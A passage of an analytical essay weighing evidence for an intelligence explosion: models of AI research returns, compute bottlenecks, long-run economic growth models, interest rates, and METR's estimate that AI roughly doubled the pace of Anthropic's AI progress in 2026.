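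The 60% figure comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour lowers it to about 30%. At the recent pace of horizon growth, the higher figure means that AI would take over about 92% of the remaining human work in a year, which seems too fast for work as messy as research. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring. Ord points out that an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

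Still, capability returns stay above 1 even if any one input to the estimate, but only one, is moved to the least favourable end of Tadepalli's range.

Efficiency returns have almost no margin. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year (about 2.5-fold). Research staff at leading AI companies have grown at 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45–2.52. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four very different estimates, and the last column of the table shows the returns each would imply alone.

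| Evidence on efficiency | Growth rate per year | Weight | Implied efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models that reach a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train language models to a fixed level | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed for a fixed level of image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
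| Training improvements that help equally at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The estimate based on the cost of running AI systems is the most relevant to the model of AI research, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a given stock of computers can support. But it relies on prices for a few systems over about a year and a half. The other three estimates cover roughly a decade but concern training.

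The lowest estimate comes from *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (2025), for which Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on the scale of training, leaving only a 2.6-fold gain that is independent of scale. Without this estimate, the weighted average would imply efficiency returns of about 1.26.

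The choice of whose research to count matters even more. Tadepalli uses staff growth at leading companies, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by only about 23% a year, which would put efficiency returns at about 4.4. Focusing on the leading companies seems reasonable because they build the most capable systems, but they also benefit from ideas that others publish. Estimates of the returns that matter most for the result can therefore range from 0.1 to 4.4, depending on choices about which careful researchers could disagree.

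### Why estimates above 1 give about even odds

Both central estimates exceed 1, which suggests an explosion, but the inputs are uncertain. Tadepalli therefore ran the calculation on 200,000 draws, each a set of random values for six inputs, such as efficiency growth and staff growth.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Capability and efficiency returns both above 1 (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only capability returns above 1 | 37% |
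| Only efficiency returns above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The estimate for efficiency returns is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1, and plausible values range from less than half to more than double that estimate. Efficiency returns therefore exceed 1 in only 56% of draws, while capability returns exceed 1 in 85%. Multiplying these shares gives 48%, but the actual result is slightly higher because slow growth in research staff raises both returns at once.

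The central estimate of 3.45 for capability is also further above 1 than the simulation's median of 2.01. Tadepalli's central values for two of the inputs, the distribution of task lengths and the ease of substituting one task for another, are more favourable than the middle of the ranges from which the simulation draws. Efficiency still has the lower returns in 80% of draws. The lower of the two returns in each draw has a median of 0.99, which is not meaningfully different from 1.

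### Experiments that need hardware

AI researchers would need computing power for experiments as well as to run. If a company has enough hardware for a hundred large experiments a month, another million AI researchers might only lengthen the queue for experiments. Tadepalli's model includes the computing power to run the AI researchers but not the computing power for their experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

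How serious this is depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computers. If it is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The loop then stalls once the hardware is fully in use, unless better software lets experiments use less computing power.

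Whitfill and Wu (2025) obtained two conflicting estimates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* According to Tadepalli, they found an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all the computing power used for research, and −0.10 (standard error 0.18) when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest current models. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense here, but −0.10 is within the margin of error of zero. The gap between the two estimates is too large to be due to chance. Which estimate applies depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments or have to test their ideas at full scale.

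Eth and Davidson give several reasons why small experiments might be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better instructions and tools for existing models. More efficient software also lets the same hardware run more experiments.

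That last reply works well if experiments stay the same size, since a tenfold gain in efficiency then allows ten times as many, but less well if researchers must always experiment on the newest and largest models. Eth and Davidson themselves worry that each past increase in hardware let researchers try methods that only work at a larger scale, so researchers may have been making the easy discoveries at each new scale. With fixed hardware, those discoveries would run out. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most of the training gains depended on scale makes this worry more serious, although it doesn't show how much progress researchers would have made if hardware had stopped growing.

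If research inputs include computing power for experiments as well as staff, efficiency returns fall from 1.07 to 0.8. Experiments account for about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies, and spending on computing power has grown much faster than staff, so including it raises the growth of research inputs from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year. Fixed hardware would limit progress further, because extra AI researchers could not run more experiments. If labour contributes in proportion to its one-third share of spending, doubling the number of researchers would then increase total research input by only about 26%.

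Experiments that need fewer resources would offset some of this, perhaps most of it, so the calculation doesn't show that the loop would stall. But adding a requirement to a model can't increase the share of draws that meet every requirement, so considering this bottleneck alone, 49% is more likely to be too high than too low.

Another obstacle is that each new model takes months to train, and a loop that has to wait for training can't speed up much. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If efficiency rose 30-fold, for example, a developer could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. They conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

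### Gains that fizzle, level off or keep accelerating

In the basic equation, AI technology reaches infinity at a finite date if r is above 1. Ord shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous, when in reality each AI system has to finish its work before the next can build on it. If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so AI technology cannot reach infinity by then.

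An old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff shows the effect of a minimum doubling time. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and work twice as fast after each doubling. The doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than a month, the speed eventually doubles once a month instead. That would still increase it about 4,000-fold each year, so a minimum time rules out a mathematical singularity but not an intelligence explosion.

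Ord thinks it quite plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress would start at the pace set by human researchers, accelerate as AI took over more of the work, continue at a fast but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and then level off as AI approached some limit. That limit might be the best possible design for a neural network, the best possible silicon chip, or a lack of training data about things people rarely write down.

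Growth can also fall between the usual categories. If AI systems improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, improvement would speed up forever without becoming infinite at any date. The first few months might still look like the start of growth that does become infinite. AI might also improve its own tools and instructions for a few quick rounds and then stop, because the underlying model hadn't changed.

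Ord shows that returns measured over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless we know how AI's rate of improvement depends on its level, because returns could later rise or fall. He would still count measured returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against. By that standard, an estimate of 1.07 with such a wide interval is hardly evidence either way.

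### What 49% of draws means

The 49% is the share of input combinations for which one model produces a software explosion. It depends on the ranges and weights Tadepalli chose, including a weight of one-sixth for the lowest estimate of efficiency growth. Without that estimate, efficiency returns would exceed 1 in roughly 70% of draws instead of 56%. Tadepalli says that the share is not the probability of an explosion, and that the data are too noisy to support a precise estimate of that probability.

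The simulation varies only the model's inputs, so someone who wants a probability has to judge separately how likely the model itself is to be wrong. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that the model leaves out nothing important, in which case she accepts the simulation's 49% chance of an explosion. She gives the other 40% to the possibility that experiments are a severe bottleneck, in which case she puts the chance at 10%. Her overall estimate is 0.6 × 49% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 33%.

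The event also differs from an intelligence explosion by 2100. A draw counts as an explosion if both returns exceed 1 by any amount, even if AI would reach a physical limit long before the acceleration became noticeable. A draw with returns of 0.95 does not count, although it could bring years of very fast progress. The model has no deadline, assumes that nobody intervenes, and doesn't require AI to far exceed human ability.

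Other omissions make an explosion look less likely than it may be. AI never takes over every research task in the model, so Tadepalli considers the model unsuitable for a world in which AI research is fully automated. The model also treats superhuman judgment about which ideas to pursue only as extra efficiency on one task, although such judgment is prominent in AI Futures Project's forecasts. And it holds hardware fixed, although companies would almost certainly keep buying and improving chips. The true chance of an intelligence explosion this century could therefore be well above or well below 49%, even if every input in the simulation were accurate.

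## The long-run record of economic growth

World economic growth has sped up markedly at least twice, around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took millennia. Another jump in the growth rate this century would therefore have precedent, and AI that can do most human work is the most commonly suggested cause. This partly answers Thorstad's argument that an explosion deserves a low prior because fast growth rarely lasts. But the record covers economic output, so it bears directly on explosive growth and only indirectly on an intelligence explosion.

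### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) divided history into eras, or modes, each with its own steady growth rate, and fitted this model to estimates of world output over two million years. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Output doubles every | Became dominant | Faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
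| Hunting | 224,000 years | About 2 million BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 144 times |

Hanson then assumed that the next mode would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes had differed from their predecessors. World output would then double about every two weeks. At 2.3 weeks, the slowest of his three figures, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year.

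His dates for the transition vary much more. If the industrial mode had ended after multiplying output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. A different measure of how long each mode lasts gives 2067 and 2075.

Two transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and Hanson's preferred version has not matched growth since he wrote. He estimated that output was then doubling about every 15 years and that a slow transition would bring this down towards 6.3 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. His other version uses four modes and fits recent growth better, but its doubling times for the next mode range from under three weeks to four years. A four-year doubling time is growth of 19% a year, which would transform the world economy but fall short of the usual 30% threshold for explosive growth.

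Hanson's model also implies that a jump would come with little warning. In his illustration, the new mode first noticeably affects growth in 2041, and within six years the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. If he is right about this, ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against a jump in the 2040s.

### Roodman's model and the route to infinity

David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (a funder now called Coefficient Giving), replaced the separate eras with one continuous rule. Without its random shocks and a small term for depreciation, the model in Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, is:

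**growth rate of Y = s × Y^B**

Y is world output, s sets the overall pace, and B is how strongly the growth rate responds to output. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant and output grows exponentially. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with output, and each doubling takes 1/2^B times as long as the one before.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B, based on data from 10,000 BC to 2019, is 0.55, so each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the last. The latest doubling took 19 years, so the next would take 13, then 8.9, then 6.1. The infinite series of future doublings would take 41 years in total, so output would become infinite around 2060. With any B above zero, output becomes infinite at some finite date, and a smaller B makes that date later.

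In a plain-language companion piece, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman explains why growth might rise with output. His example is an economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to invest, so each of the four rises from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up because people invest in technology as well as in everything else. Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society becomes.

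With the shocks included, the model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Starting from 2019 output, the model implies a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that this never happens. Tom Davidson, then a colleague of Roodman's, noted in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model implies a 50% chance that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2043.

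These figures are unsuitable as credences because they assume that the model is right, and Roodman's own checks show that it misses important features of the record. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model would have predicted from earlier history, and growth in recent decades has been slower. For output to reach infinity in 2047 with a B of 0.55, the simple equation requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the doubling of output since 2000 works out at only 3.7% a year.

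The date is also sensitive to the choice of data, though only slightly to errors in the ancient figures. When Roodman raised or lowered those figures in proportion to their uncertainty, the median moved to 2043 or 2050. With the data stopped in 2000, using a different series for early output moved the median from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed. When he fitted the model to population alone, the median was 2175.

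Roodman does not expect infinite output, because new technology takes time to spread, people adapt to changing circumstances, and the economy needs energy and natural resources. When he added resources that growth depletes to a related model, output shot up and then collapsed. He takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the long-run path is unstable and could lead to a boom, a crash or some mixture of the two. The model therefore supports giving some probability to extreme outcomes, including explosion and collapse, but it doesn't show how likely each is.

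### Why growth stopped accelerating

In the 1960 population model that Thorstad mentions, which used the same kind of equation, population becomes infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date apparently given as a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Output per person in the richest countries has not accelerated either. In the United States it has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

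Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined how likely growth above 30% a year is by 2100, and offered an explanation for both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke around 1880 because people began to have fewer children as they grew richer. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards, as Davidson says this theory predicts. If AI could replace people in both production and research, extra output could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, restarting the loop.

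This is the most persuasive form of the argument from history, because it explains why a century of steady growth need not continue. It also makes the historical record less useful as independent evidence, because on Davidson's account growth accelerates again only if AI substitutes very well for human labour, and data from 10,000 BC can't show whether AI will do so. The record therefore supports the conditional claim that growth would probably accelerate if the number of workers and researchers could again rise with output.

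Even that conditional claim depends on whether growth accelerated steadily before 1880. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) found most of the data on premodern growth extremely unreliable. The economist Michael Kremer's influential 1993 version of the steady-acceleration theory used population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC that, as far as Garfinkel could tell, came from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel agreed that growth rose around the Industrial Revolution, but concluded that a one-off transition explained the evidence at least as well as a long, steady acceleration.

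In the discussion that followed, one commenter accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 might be too poor to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the AD 1 population could erase the apparent acceleration. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for a continuous trend. The data since 1500 are much better and show growth accelerating over centuries, which does not fit well with a single jump between two steady rates. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in proportion to output (a B of 1), whereas any B above zero leads to a singularity. Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and he put significant weight on the possibility that those episodes are all in the past.

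The possibility that growth accelerates in rare episodes matters more for this century than the quality of the ancient data. If growth works this way, we have two or three past examples and no reliable way to tell whether there will be another.

Recent research makes the default forecast look slower still. Economists usually assume that total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a constant percentage. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence across countries and periods that it rises by a constant amount instead. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, for example, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it reaches 200. The paper also found that professional forecasters' predictions fit this pattern.

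Research spending rose over much of the same period, so constant gains suggest that returns to research across the whole economy fall quite steeply. This supports the view that ideas are getting harder to find, although returns in AI software could be very different. Additive growth does not rule out jumps. An earlier paper, *Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023), finds that the yearly gains increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Those jumps were far smaller than the ones Hanson describes, and the last was nearly a century ago.

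### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked for early signs of a singularity in American data, defining it as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He argued that fast progress in computing does not have to speed up the economy, because consumers still need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. The effect depends on how easily information can replace these other goods and inputs. If it replaces them easily, spending shifts towards the fast-improving part of the economy, which raises overall growth. If it doesn't, the slow-improving parts come to dominate spending, and further progress in computing has little effect on overall growth.

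This reasoning gave him seven things to check, one on the consumers' side and six on the producers'.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share on industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No acceleration | Negative |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Share has risen since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
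| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Fell 1.4% a year in 1960–90 and 0.5% in 2000–12 | Negative |
| The capital stock grows ever faster, relative to output | Ratio fell slightly in both periods | Negative |
| Information technology and intellectual property make up a growing share of capital | Intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, over 100 years away |
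| Wages grow faster | Growth slowed from 1.8% a year in 1960–90 to 1.1% in 2000–13 | Negative |

Five of the seven tests were negative, and Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The two positive tests would put it a century or more away if the trends continued. But he also estimates that capital's share of income would reach the key threshold of 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, so this test alone doesn't firmly rule out a singularity this century. In a revised version of the paper, published in 2021, he again concluded that the singularity was not near.

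Some technologists reply that official statistics miss much of what computing contributes, such as free apps. Nordhaus calculated that even a severe undercount of consumer technology would lower measured productivity growth by only 0.025 percentage points a year. He appears to have misplaced a decimal point, because consumers' purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of the economy, and missing 10% annual growth in them would lower the measure by 0.25 points. That is meaningful compared with ordinary productivity growth but trivial compared with 20% growth, so the corrected figure still doesn't support the case for an approaching singularity.

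The more serious problem is that the data end in 2012 or 2013, before the systems that prompted the current debate. The tests also extend slow trends in a straight line, which is a poor way to predict when growth will accelerate. And Nordhaus's model leaves out the feedback loop that defines an intelligence explosion. In a typical simulation, which Hanson describes in the blog post *Failed Singularity Model*, technology improves capital by a constant 10% a year, and growth speeds up only because capital gradually accounts for more of the economy. The tests are therefore decent evidence that computing was not about to transform the American economy in 2015, but they provide little evidence about whether AI could take over AI research.

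### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors have money at stake, so bond prices offer another check. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, and both push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). In the standard economic formula:

**real interest rate ≈ impatience + θ × expected growth in consumption**

Here θ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1% a year and θ is 1, then 2% growth gives a real interest rate of about 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives about 31%. Even a modest probability of such fast growth should noticeably raise rates. If investors gave a 10% chance to 30% growth in some year and a 90% chance to 2% growth, the same assumptions would put the safe real rate for that year at about 5.3%.

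Long-term real interest rates in rich countries remain in the low single digits, which suggests that investors don't expect explosive growth soon, or haven't acted on the expectation. But rates are an imprecise measure of growth expectations, because government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks also move them. Fear of catastrophe would push them up too, since people who doubt they have a future have little reason to save. If most gains from AI went to a small group of owners, ordinary savers might not expect to be richer. Investors may also be wrong, as the forecasters in the 2022 tournament were about AI benchmarks. And few bonds run for more than thirty years, so their prices contain almost no information about the second half of the century.

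### From the record to a probability

People who look at the same economic evidence reach very different odds. In an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant said that economic arguments of this kind would leave him "probably" below 50% for a singularity by 2100, but with a meaningful probability of one soon. Another inferred from the paper's tests that Nordhaus, who gave no figure in the paper, would probably not put the chance above 10%.

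Much of the gap comes from how heavily people weigh the last fifty years against the previous ten thousand. The first participant thought that periods of slow growth tend to persist, and that this should delay Roodman's projected date of 2047 by at least 20 to 40 years. A delay of that length would put the date between 2067 and 2087, still within this century. Someone who thinks that the old acceleration depended on population growth, and that AI will never fully replace workers, has no reason to start from 2047.

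The other main disagreement is over how completely AI can substitute for people. Essential work that AI can't do could hold back a whole economy, much as bottlenecks could hold back research. If AI can do all the work, including building more machines, no human step would slow Davidson's loop. The median expert forecast only 5% growth in the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario, which implies strong limits.

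None of these figures can be used as the probability of an intelligence explosion. An explosion could precede explosive growth by years, or never produce it if the economy turned out to depend on things that greater intelligence can't supply quickly, such as land, energy or human attention. Economic statistics are therefore likely to be a late indicator. If AI has begun to speed up its own development, the first signs should appear inside the companies that build it.

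## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

On 5 November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If that is right, a weak form of the feedback loop that Good imagined in 1965 is already operating at Anthropic. OpenAI's own figures, published less than two weeks later, suggest a much smaller acceleration.

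### From faster coding to faster progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research vary widely, partly because they measure different things. If a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that half ten times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, she finishes her work in 55% of the time, so her productivity rises about 1.8-fold. The pace at which her company's models improve will probably rise by less, because she still has to wait for experiments and because part of the improvement always came from bigger computers. The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure of the speedup, because AI could write 90% of the code and save little time if people had to check every line.

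Randomised trials are the best way to measure individual productivity, but they have become harder to run. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR paid 57 software developers $50 an hour, asked them to list their tasks in advance, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. The following February, METR (2026) wrote that the difficulty came from wider adoption of AI. People who rely on AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) presumably don't want to give them up.

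Researchers therefore have to infer productivity from other data. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's total output in every economic model he considered. That assumption about the code is a big one, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

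Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much more research labour it would take to double the overall pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. If training compute (the computing power used to train models) and better algorithms each supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. In Cotra's simple model, research labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms. Algorithmic progress therefore rises only with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much labour.

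| Researchers work faster by a factor of | Algorithms improve faster by | AI progress overall is faster by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

On these assumptions, Kwa's twofold gain would make models improve only about 20% faster. Cotra allows for other values and estimates that doubling overall progress would take four to nine times as much labour as before. She thinks the figure is now nearer ten, because faster research has also used up the easy discoveries faster. She compares a tenfold increase to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

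### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Their access included test scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of algorithms, headcounts, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to a METR summary reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive.

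The main evidence that METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this scale at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That amounts to about two years of earlier progress in one. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave METR anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that almost every version of the analysis still came out at around two. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

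Much of the recent trend depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. The Indian Express lists three, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model, had earlier given a speed-up of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

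METR's overall estimate, "around twice", is a judgment that draws on the index and on evidence it could not publish. METR wrote that it "would not be surprised" if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or to 3, but it attached no probability to that range. In news accounts, Rodriguez writes that the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3, and thezvi calls those numbers a confidence interval. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 applies only to the index. A wider range for the overall estimate makes sense, since the index could rise quickly without research as a whole speeding up by the same factor.

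METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess was that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI's help would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, rather than 2.

Timing is one reason to believe AI plays a large part. According to Rodriguez, the trend steepens around October 2025, when Claude became good enough to write code for hours on its own. A burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but she argues that these can't explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Its reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are largely secret, so the 80% figure is much less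 certain than the acceleration.

METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, computing power or better algorithms, and found no evidence of a significant one. It had little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### Reasons to doubt the twofold figure

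METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, acknowledges that even researchers at both organisations who saw the redacted evidence were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

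Outsiders therefore have to trust METR more than they would like. It takes no payment from AI companies but depends on them for access. Mother Jones reports that one co-author declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. Nothing suggests that this changed the conclusion, and METR had already criticised the company in May. METR (2026) wrote then that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because its argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

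People can at least debate the index in public. According to Rodriguez, Ord thinks its curve shows a smaller speedup, because Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates that progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the index was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That is a fair defence of METR's judgment, but it gives others no way to test it. As a partial check, Tadepalli compared the claim with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and was convinced.

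The size of the measured speed-up depends on the earlier rate as much as the recent one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case an ordinary pace afterwards would look like a speed-up. Epoch AI found that AI progress in general had also sped up since 2023 on three of four measures of capability, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. A baseline that begins in March 2024 includes some months before these models existed, so it could exaggerate the later acceleration. But they first appeared about a year before Anthropic's curve steepened, so they are unlikely to explain all of it.

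Higher spending is another possible cause of the acceleration. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they left open how much of the gain came from AI. Anthropic did have more to spend: *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd 2026) estimated in the spring of 2026 that its revenue was growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- or fourfold at OpenAI. METR's finding rules out training compute as the cause, but not the other things that money can buy.

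The index covers only well-specified tasks, such as coding problems with a checkable answer. AI could improve quickly at these while improving slowly at choosing a research direction, which many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected to be harder for machines. The index may also sometimes miss real gains. METR noted that improvement in AI's scores on mathematics tests had not sped up much even as AI helped to settle open mathematical problems.

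Self-reports add little evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate a few months earlier for a previous model, Mythos 5. Cotra points out that 12 is close to the tenfold gain her simple model implies. METR, however, called the polls very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain differs from a company's. The polls therefore do little to confirm Cotra's model, whose inputs are also guesses.

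Based on the public evidence alone, a speed-up factor of about 1.5 is a reasonable estimate, though it is uncertain how much of that came from AI. METR says that evidence that isn't public supports a higher figure, which is a good reason to raise the estimate most of the way to two. A factor of exactly one, meaning no speed-up, is hard to defend because even Ord's interpretation implies a substantial acceleration.

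### Anthropic's threshold and what Claude "leads"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI's own work on research is plausibly the cause. The company then plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its AI development more closely, so the difference between a speed-up of 1.9 times and 2 times could affect what it does.

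In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in its public risk report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the company's private numbers for the same period. The public statement was true, but with an uncertainty of several tenths in either direction, 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. METR, quoted by KSL, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In September, the system card for another model, Opus 5.5, gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, also without claiming a sustained doubling.

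Most of the rise in the published figures, from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9, probably comes from which models each analysis included. The private August data already implied 1.97, slightly more than METR's figure in November, so the sequence is not evidence that the acceleration itself grew during the autumn.

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. According to Rodriguez, it soon said in a later filing that it had met the threshold, based on its current pace and the progress it expected from its next models. The policy counts expected progress, so Anthropic could say this without having measured a sustained doubling. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with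 the company's own analysis of its speed.

Anthropic also reported in September that, by its own index, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this index. METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Both reports can be true, because Claude leads work under human supervision, and a quarter of the work may contain much less than a quarter of the important decisions.

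The index alone can't explain a doubling of research speed. If a quarter of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only a third faster. Most of the speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the other three-quarters. Anthropic's staff told METR that such assistance was the main way AI contributed, though they also described early signs that AI might soon do more alone.

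An outside test gives some idea of how far AI agents get without people. METR gave six models the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, each model had a budget of up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 achieved a real improvement of about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while two older models achieved none. METR estimated that people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain.

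That is a poor result for the AI, but the test was hard because the contestants had already found the obvious improvements. The models were also older than the ones behind Anthropic's recent gains, so the contest is better evidence about AI in the first half of 2026 than about the systems METR saw in October.

### OpenAI's figures

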